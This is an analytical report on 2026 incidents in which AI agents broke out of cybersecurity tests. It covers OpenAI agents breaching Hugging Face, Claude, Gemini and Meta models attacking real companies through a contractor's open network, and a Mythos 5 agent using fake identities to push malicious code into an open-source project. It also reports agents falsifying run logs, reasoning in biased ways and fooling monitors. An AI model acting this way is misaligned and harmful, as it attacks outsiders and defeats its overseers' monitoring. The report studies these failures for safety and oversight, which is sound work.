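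OpenAI's engineers were still developing automated shutdown capabilities in September, according to a company letter to two House Democrats described in Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

A kill switch also has to work when agents have taken over part of the environment. On 19 July the agents had administrator access to a research cluster, and they might have been able to block a shutdown command run from it. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the controls. The switch should therefore be on a separate system with its own credentials, and staff should test it by stopping real runs.

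Even a reliable switch ends only the runs, and METR found that some agents had set up programs to send information back to the message board after their runs were over. Stolen credentials and copied files also remain usable. A stop procedure therefore needs a second stage, in which staff revoke access, remove what the agents left behind and warn any outside organisation the agents may have reached.

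### Would the new monitor have prevented the breach?

OpenAI says that the monitor it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The timing is plausible, because agents had regained internet access more than three days before they first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. They also wrote openly about what they were doing. One agent noted in its reasoning that the group was attacking an outside company and was arguably not authorised to.

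However, the evidence for the claim is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI tested its monitors on an attack it had already studied. OpenAI had adjusted the monitors for its review of past runs, so that they would catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed monitor had the same adjustments, its success on this attack is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one.

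OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate with the claim. That rate matters in a hacking test because permitted behaviour can resemble an attack. If the monitor wrongly paged staff about one run in 1,000, 20,000 runs would produce 20 false pages. Staff who receive many false pages may dismiss later ones, as Anthropic's reviewers did with some warnings about its training environments.

The monitor also depends partly on models writing down their actual reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work by Anthropic, showing that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. The monitor also checks actions, which partly protects it against misleading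 reasoning.

The more serious problem is that people had already received an alert in June and stopped nothing. That alert came two weeks before the breach, while the new monitor would have given them only a day. On 19 July, by contrast, responders began stopping runs within six hours. A page on 9 or 10 July would probably have prevented the breach if they had responded as they did on 19 July, but it would have made no difference if they had responded as they did in June.

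OpenAI's claim is therefore about detection. Whether the breach would have been prevented depends mostly on the 30-minute rule and whether staff follow it. An unannounced drill would provide better evidence than replaying old transcripts. Testers could trigger a severe alert during a real evaluation, preferably at night, and measure how long the runs take to stop.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

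OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They used this material to count about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack.

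For METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, selected because the agents had used the message board. METR estimates that it ended up with a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. It substantially revised its findings over these visits, so a single two-day visit would have given a much poorer picture.

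The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had investigated the incident and whether its planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the earlier message boards in training and the takeover of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. METR saw only one transcript from before the server was wiped on 6 July, so the information about the alerts and who decided what comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

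The researchers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run experiments on the main research model, so they could not test how it would have behaved with different instructions or an easier task. OpenAI had encrypted the model and said its own researchers could no longer use it either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

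METR used AI agents to read most of the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One of them described a malicious code change without making clear that it was malicious. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. An automated monitor built on a similar model could be too lenient in the same way, which is a reason to use models from more than one developer.

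METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the run records it reviewed. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Testers should therefore keep the authoritative logs on a system that the tested model cannot reach.

Some members of Congress wanted a broader inquiry. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) published his complaint that the investigation had a "limited scope" and that OpenAI had failed to release the logs lawmakers had requested. Sen. Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

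By then, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication earlier in the year, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This may be consistent with METR's finding that only a small minority of the relevant communication took place away from OpenAI's package server during the week it studied. But the figure of 1,200 agents covers one message board in one week, so it cannot be used as a total for the months in which OpenAI's staff were receiving the earlier warnings.

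## Anthropic's contractor-built tests, and the cases at Meta and Google

OpenAI's agents had to break through a boundary to reach the internet, but in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026, there was no boundary to begin with. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several leading developers, had built all four test environments. Meta, Google and OpenAI have since confirmed that their models also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests.

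### The mismatch between the prompt and the network

Each of Anthropic's incidents began when a Claude model with reduced safeguards attempted a capture-the-flag task. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines it was working on did. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known about the open connection until July.

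The prompts also lacked a scope statement, which lists the targets, actions and networks allowed in a test. The model therefore had false information about the network and no rule for where to stop.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, the contractor Irregular says the internet access was unintentional. It also argues that controlled access is sometimes essential to a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. One lesson it lists is the need for a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup and assumptions with customers. The two companies apparently had no shared record in which somebody could have compared the prompt with the network settings.

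Either company could have found the mismatch by trying to open a public website from inside the environment before the first run. Anthropic acknowledged that it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand and monitor logs during the runs.

The schedule left little time for such checks, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. But a connection test takes minutes, and one failed test would have been enough to delay the launch. The opening also lasted for months, as the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from January 2026 and Google's from May.

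### What the models reached

The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The table combines Anthropic's July report with its September assessment.

| Model | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An outside machine, with administrator rights; more credentials and one person's personal information | The run reached its limit on the amount of text processed |
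| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company's live application, with credentials and several hundred rows of data; in one run the model apparently deleted a user's account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that installed its malicious software package, and a security company's live database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
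| Internal research model | One company's systems, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script | The model recognised that the company was real and stopped |

In three of the incidents, the model turned to outside systems after its assigned task had stalled. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found a real company with nearly the same name. The research model lost its target when the environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 accidentally disconnected its target, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to give up. The command for ending the task failed because of a fault in Anthropic's evaluation harness, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

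A harness that checked whether the target was still running could have ended the last two runs before any harm occurred. A reviewer reading the test plan might have caught the problem with the 24-hour limit, since some runs lasted longer.

Mythos 5 instead decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for its target to install it. A document in the simulated company had mentioned a package that did not exist on PyPI, and the model planned to use that name. Anthropic is unsure whether the test's designers intended this solution. The model spent most of the session trying to open an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number.

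The package was online for less than an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. One company's scanner leaked a credential, which the model used to enter the company's database.

Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic security systems with removing the package. In his newsletter *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) links to an article he wrote for the Austrian newspaper Der Standard. Its headline credits a man from Vienna with stopping the package. Both accounts could be true if an outside report prompted the automatic removal. Hakan also describes how an outsider worked out which package Anthropic's model had uploaded. PyPI's defences worked quickly, but Anthropic learned of the attack only from its own review in July.

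### The search for the incidents

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding signs that models might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents a day later, so the evaluations were already off when it confirmed the first break-in, as a standing stop rule would require.

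For its July search, Anthropic relied on AI agents to review 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, by then about seven months old. Anthropic had not known which of its tests had internet access, much as OpenAI had lacked a complete list of its model's versions.

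Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is limited evidence that the search was thorough. A search that caught 70 per cent of such incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time, if detections were independent. Claude may also have been too ready to accept another Claude model's explanations. In a later test, one of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

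The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Testers therefore cannot rely on complaints from outsiders to learn that a test has gone wrong. One model using a weak password leaves far fewer traces than the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards is not much safer. A random 1 per cent sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six runs with break-ins. A 10 per cent sample would have had a 47 per cent chance, but it would still have had a 90 per cent chance of missing the Mythos 5 run. Reviewers would also have had to read each transcript to the end, because Irregular reports that the attacks usually came hundreds of turns into a run. Even a complete review would come too late to stop a model from copying a company's data.

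Irregular says live monitoring is also difficult, because most existing monitors flag even the attacks that a hacking test permits. A rule that stops the test on any internet connection avoids much of this problem, because it does not depend on what the model was trying to do.

### Anthropic's change of mind about the cause

In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they were offline and asked to attack something, so they could reasonably mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three involved, had stopped by itself.

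On 9 September Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation. It said its claims about what the models believed were too strong, given that its evidence was what the models had written. It now identified two forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

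Much of the evidence comes from resampling experiments. Researchers cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, edit what the model sees, and let the model continue from there many times. If a false belief is driving the behaviour, evidence against the belief should change the behaviour.

Evidence that the systems were real had little effect on whether Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox. Anthropic restarted the model at the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When researchers added signs that the systems were real, the model wrote that they might be real in about 88 per cent of continuations, up from about 11 per cent. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of them, much as before.

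An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet had a much larger effect. After this appeared in a line of output, the model never continued with its original upload, though in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. The July explanation may therefore be partly right, because this result suggests that accurate information about the network could have prevented the attack.

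Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems, whereas during the run the model had clearly reached that conclusion about only 1 per cent of its actions. This comparison may overstate the bias. The omitted context included Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access, so part of the gap may reflect the model's reliance on the prompt.

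Another experiment is harder to explain in that way. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 per cent of answers. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15 per cent, although the prompt had not changed and there was more evidence that the internet was real.

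Anthropic's tools for interpreting the model's internal activity also showed some signs of doubts that the model had not written down, but the company considers those results inconclusive.

The research model rarely repeated its decision to stop. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If that chance were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would still be attacking after 100 actions in 57 per cent of cases. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might continue for much longer.

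Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated attacking it as permitted, because the company was reachable from the exercise network and the names matched. Adding a domain registration record showing that the business was years old barely changed how often the model interacted with the company's site, from 69 per cent of continuations to 67 per cent. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 per cent, and most of those interactions only read the site. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

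### The replication and its limits

To test more models, Anthropic recreated the incidents in simulation, using tasks that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor simulated the surrounding environment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outside system, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The figures for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were 31 and 33 per cent.

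These rates do not predict how often such behaviour would occur in an ordinary test, because the auditor was trying to provoke misconduct and the tasks were impossible by design. The two newer models also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Such a model might still be safe on a real network if it could reliably tell real environments from simulated ones, but the incidents are evidence that models cannot.

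The comparison with older models is less encouraging than the one with Mythos 5. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21 and 22 per cent, lower than both newer models, yet versions of these older models had attacked real organisations. Opus 4.7 caused what Anthropic in July called the most serious impact. A rate of about 30 per cent therefore does not justify relaxing containment.

Another set of tests gave the models ordinary coding tasks that they could complete only by crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. This kind of recklessness therefore also occurs outside hacking exercises, and Anthropic's later models show less of it.

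### What containment and training can each do

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is a strong argument for fixing containment first, because a blocked connection works on every run regardless of the model's reasoning, while better training only makes harmful behaviour less frequent.

Internet access made the attacks possible but does not fully explain them, because a model also had to look for another target and attack it. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations and says that models stayed inside the simulated environment in the vast majority of runs. In the incident covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 behaved badly again when AISI had deliberately given it internet access, so correcting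 a misconfigured network would not have been enough.

One likely contributor was Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. The company had trained two versions, one of them with early exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that these exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them more usable, so it released that one. It now calls this decision a mistake.

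In a later experiment, Anthropic gave an intermediate version of the model a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower means less biased reasoning, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. The company has not found a single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in its training runs but did not become more common as training went on.

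Some of the most useful remedies fall between containment and training, such as giving a model a way to end a broken task. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could do this without penalty if it had a valid reason. When the replay began near the point where the target went down, the model gave up within four turns every time. When it began later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. A working exit takes almost no effort to provide, and the Opus 4.6 incident is a reason to test it before the run.

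A scope statement is just as easy to add, but its effect may fade. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope came immediately before a harmful action, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. Researchers inserted these reminders into a run that was already going wrong, so a statement at the start might work better. But one sentence may not stay effective for 34 hours, so a harness could repeat the scope at intervals.

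Nearly all this evidence about the models comes from Anthropic. METR agreed in September to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Those terms are much broader than those it had at OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate METR review from October, relied solely on that risk report, so it does not settle the cause of the incidents.

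### The same contractor at Meta, OpenAI and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026) reports that Meta told the BBC the hack happened during an evaluation by Irregular.

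OpenAI also had a case in Irregular's tests, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. It said that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test systems connected to the internet while the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic described its own incidents in almost the same way. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that all three developers pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. Irregular replied that the episode was not a "sandbox escape" and that no issues remained open.

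Google's case became public last. The company confirmed in September that Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May, also during an Irregular test. Menon (2026) reported in *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* that the models got in by guessing a password and using login details exposed online. They reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

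Irregular has since confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue and that it told the developers concerned in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Anthropic had told Irregular about its own incidents on 27 July. The order of events suggests that Anthropic's review, which OpenAI's disclosure had prompted, brought the other cases to light. Google, at least, heard about its models' break-ins about two months after they happened.

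The single issue described by the contractor, Irregular, does not account for every incident. In August, Irregular traced the issue to one scenario, in which the model played an accomplice to a malicious employee. The engineers had invented a company name without realising that it matched a real internet domain. The instructions gave the target's addresses inside the test network, but a few models targeted the real domain instead. This explanation fits the Opus 4.7 incident but not Mythos 5's package or the research model's attack, which Anthropic says took place in different scenarios. All of Anthropic's incidents had the open connection in common, so a better check on names would have prevented only some of them.

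Constantin argues that the incidents are about supplier management rather than model capability, because they involved one misconfigured environment rather than four developers losing control of four models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also places the problem in the supply chain for evaluations. Both are right about how the models reached the internet, but neither explains why Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it knew to be real. Too little has been published about the Meta and Google models to show whether they reasoned similarly.

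### Who was responsible for checking

Anthropic supplied the model, turned off its safeguards, wrote the prompt and ran the harness with the broken exit command. Irregular built the network, chose the fictional names and set up the target machines. Nobody seems to have been responsible for checking that the two companies' parts of the test fitted together.

Under change control, one named person would approve the whole configuration, including the contractor's part. That person would most naturally work for the developer, which decides which safeguards to remove and knows the most about an unreleased model. Outside testing could lose some of its value if the developer controlled every detail, so the developer can let the contractor design the tasks while still asking for proof that the network is closed, such as the record of a failed connection attempt just before the run.

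Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It has since introduced requirements for outside parties that run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, began expanding its manual review of runs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

The contractor also plans to check its fictional names repeatedly, because somebody could register a matching domain after the test is designed. Testers could instead register the domain themselves or use a name that internet standards reserve for examples, although a model might recognise a reserved name and conclude that the target is fake. Checking names is a backup to sealing the test environment, because a model in a sealed environment cannot reach the real company whatever its name is.

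One fault in Irregular's test environments affected four developers, and each could have examined its own runs without learning that the others had the same problem. As their shared contractor, only Irregular could warn all four and withdraw the test everywhere at once. A contract could require it to do both within hours of the first confirmed break-in.

Public disclosure was much less coordinated. Irregular wrote in August that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its case until about five weeks later. Google had known about the break-ins since the end of July and had judged that it did not need to make them public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

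## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with permitted internet access

AISI deliberately connected its tests to the internet, whereas the connection in Anthropic's tests was a mistake. In July 2026, agents in AISI's tests acted against strangers. For change control, the question is when AISI's acceptance of the risk should have expired.

### The design and the result

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which simulate the networks of real organisations. In July, it ran seven models on a new range and an existing one to compare the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. The agents worked inside virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems. AISI switched off the developers' misuse filters and allowed open internet access, as it normally did in its cyber tests.

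In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the scope of the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21 per cent) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3 per cent) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

At this rate, a small supervised trial would probably have exposed the problem. If each Mythos 5 run independently had a 21 per cent chance of going out of scope, there would have been about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of ten runs did so. The true chance was probably lower for the earliest runs, because some later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online.

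AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the range without leaving the intended scope. The faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, since agents in some other runs had the instructions they needed and still went out of scope.

AISI also hadn't told the agents what they must not do online. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists this as one of five possible contributing factors given in the institute's technical report. AISI had not thought there was a clear need for such instructions, because developers had already trained the models to behave as intended.

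### The attack on a software project

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted a change and created several fake identities to press one maintainer to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

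The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code. AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people this way. Separately, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge.

A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

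AISI then worked with GitHub, where the agent had submitted the code, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. An impact assessment that listed only computer systems would have missed these users. The agent could reach them without breaking into anything, because anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change or write a message.

### A fast stop after late detection

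On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious code change. AISI declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines. After OpenAI's alert in June, its on-call staff had advised letting the tests continue.

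But the out-of-scope behaviour had begun on 25 July, about three days before the alert. Stopping the runs in one minute instead of an hour would have shortened the episode by only 1 or 2 per cent. A monitor that raised the alarm within an hour of the first action would have cut it from three days to about two hours, even with the same response time.

The alert also depended on the agent happening to use Tor, which it did to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Ordinary connections to GitHub were allowed and would have been hard to distinguish from those of an agent downloading tools. If GitHub had not restricted the agent, AISI might have learned of the attack much later, perhaps from the maintainer.

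AISI had granted internet access so that agents could download tools, so a live monitor could have ended the run whenever an agent tried to create an account, post a message or upload a file to an outside site. This simple rule requires no judgment about what the model believes or intends. The monitor would need to see the content of the agent's requests, however, because the site's name alone would not distinguish a download from a malicious submission.

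### When the accepted risk needed a fresh review

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The cyber ranges were an exception, which the institute had justified with earlier models in mind and then left in place.

Under change control, the new range and the stronger models would each have required a new assessment before the July exercise. Several other events could have prompted a review, including some AISI had reported.

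| Date in 2026 | Event | What it meant for the accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small company network | A model could carry out a whole attack without help |
| April | AISI reports that an agent in one of its sandboxes identified the institute and inferred who was operating it | Agents could learn more about their surroundings than testers intended |
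| May | AISI finds that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone is doubling faster than before | Risk assessments would go out of date sooner |
| 21 July | AISI reports cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations | Agents were already departing from the intended route |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role in the attack on Hugging Face | A similar kind of test had harmed an outside organisation |
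| 23 July | Anthropic stops all its cybersecurity evaluations | Another tester considered the risk serious enough to pause |

AISI's agents first went out of scope on 25 July, two days after Anthropic's pause. A rule suspending internet access whenever a comparable test elsewhere harmed an outsider would therefore have prevented the incident if someone had applied it within four days of OpenAI's disclosure.

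The April and May findings are harder to turn into triggers because models improve gradually. If every small update required a full review, approval would soon become a formality, so somebody has to decide how much improvement requires a new approval. One option is a capability threshold, such as the first time a model completes an existing range. Another is an expiry date for each approval, which would also catch changes that nobody had thought to list.

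A review might still have approved the same access. AISI says the behaviour was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated, and its reviewers could have underestimated it too. They would have been more likely to catch the problem if they had also asked who would notice an attack on an outsider, and how soon. They could have answered that without predicting what Mythos 5 would do, as long as they knew that nobody had built a monitor to watch these runs.

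### The October replays

AISI then investigated the model's reasoning. In the original run, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it had mistaken them for characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that mistake explained the attack.

During a long run, the harness condenses the earlier record into a summary so that the model can keep working. Starting from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, the researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the replies so that nothing reached the outside world. They also asked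 the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

On average, it took about four additions before Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

Anthropic's replay of its own Mythos 5 incident had more encouraging results, perhaps partly because Anthropic put its correction in a new line of output, while AISI put its information in a summary of earlier work. Testers still cannot rely on correct information to stop an attack.

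An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples (12 per cent). At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in ten runs that reached the same point would be about 72 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that testers would usually put such an instruction in the main prompt, where it might have a different effect.

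Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the gap was clear in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, made no attacks, perhaps partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test.

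Mythos 5 also used poor arguments to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. It often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human developers keep such files too. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors had been random, some should have supported the opposite conclusion.

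Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model. A monitor that looks for signs of doubt in a model's written reasoning would therefore miss many attacks. The institute is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

### The case for open access

Tighter boundaries can make a test underestimate a model's abilities. A real attacker can look up documentation, download the latest tools and rent servers. If the model fails without these, testers may report that it lacks a dangerous ability it would have shown with a normal internet connection. Governments and developers use these results to decide which protections a model needs, so an underestimate could put far more people at risk than a single bad test run.

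The open connection also let AISI observe goal-directed deception, which it had until then regarded as largely theoretical. Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a maintainer. It could not have deceived anyone in a sealed range with no people in it.

A second difficulty is that models behave differently when constrained. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the July breach, for example, using the harness and prompt from one of its products reduced attacks outside the task by a factor of more than 100.

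A tester who used that prompt to make an evaluation safer would be studying a much more restrained model. The results might describe the product well, but they could be misleading about how the model would behave for a criminal who writes different instructions or someone who has stolen the model.

Models may also behave better when they can tell an environment is artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. A sealed environment that a model easily recognises may reveal little about how the model would behave on a real network.

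These are good reasons for realistic tests, but not all of them require the live internet. Järviniemi and colleagues later built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could launch a supply-chain attack on people unrelated to its task. They tested eight models and found that others besides Mythos 5 attacked. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute could therefore study this behaviour without putting real maintainers at risk, although it might not have known to look for it without the July incident.

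### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. The conflict between realism and containment is easier to handle once a tester decides which kind of evaluation a run is.

The July exercise was a capability evaluation to find out whether a model could break into the simulated network. The model needed good tools, up-to-date information and enough time, but not access to real maintainers. AISI could also have told it to leave outsiders alone, because attacking them wasn't part of the intended solution.

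OpenAI's hundredfold reduction supports giving such instructions in capability evaluations. However, the instructions may also make a model less effective against its assigned target. A tester can check by running the same tasks with and without them in a sealed environment. If the scores are about the same, the tester can use the safer prompt with little loss of effectiveness. If they differ, the tester can keep the permissive prompt and strengthen the boundary.

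The reduction is too small to replace a boundary. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredfold cut would have left about seven. The effect might have been larger because the agents helped one another, but even one agent with a working credential can do serious damage.

Alignment evaluations differ because a warning in the prompt can hide the tendency that the tester wants to observe. The model must have a real choice between good and bad behaviour, but the tester can simulate the victims. The tester should also run the model both with the harness and prompt that customers will use and with a bare prompt. A low rate of attacks under the product's prompt is evidence about the product, but only weak evidence of how the same model behaves under other instructions.

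Simulation remains the weak point of these evaluations. A model that behaves well after recognising a test may behave worse elsewhere, so good behaviour is less informative than bad. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had also said that real people were simulated.

### The sealed test in December

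AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most evaluation work could resume. By then the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and reassessed how it designed the tests and their environments. The pause lasted about two months, a substantial loss of time for a body that tests models before their release.

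On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports a test under much tighter conditions. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. The models again ran without their cyber safeguards, but this time the range had no internet connection, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

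OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

The two stronger models showed the dangerous ability even in isolation. A success in a sealed test sets a lower limit on a model's ability, because internet access could only have added to its options. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret, because an attacker could have given it online tools that the range lacked. Testers therefore need wider access mainly when a model fails and somebody wants to treat that failure as evidence that it lacks the ability.

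This test also had an early configuration mistake, which gave the models access to internal resources beyond AISI's intended boundary, though neither model obtained login credentials that way. The mistake makes the result somewhat harder to interpret, but the models had no internet connection and so no obvious route from those resources to an outside organisation. In July, by contrast, an agent that went beyond its task could immediately contact strangers.

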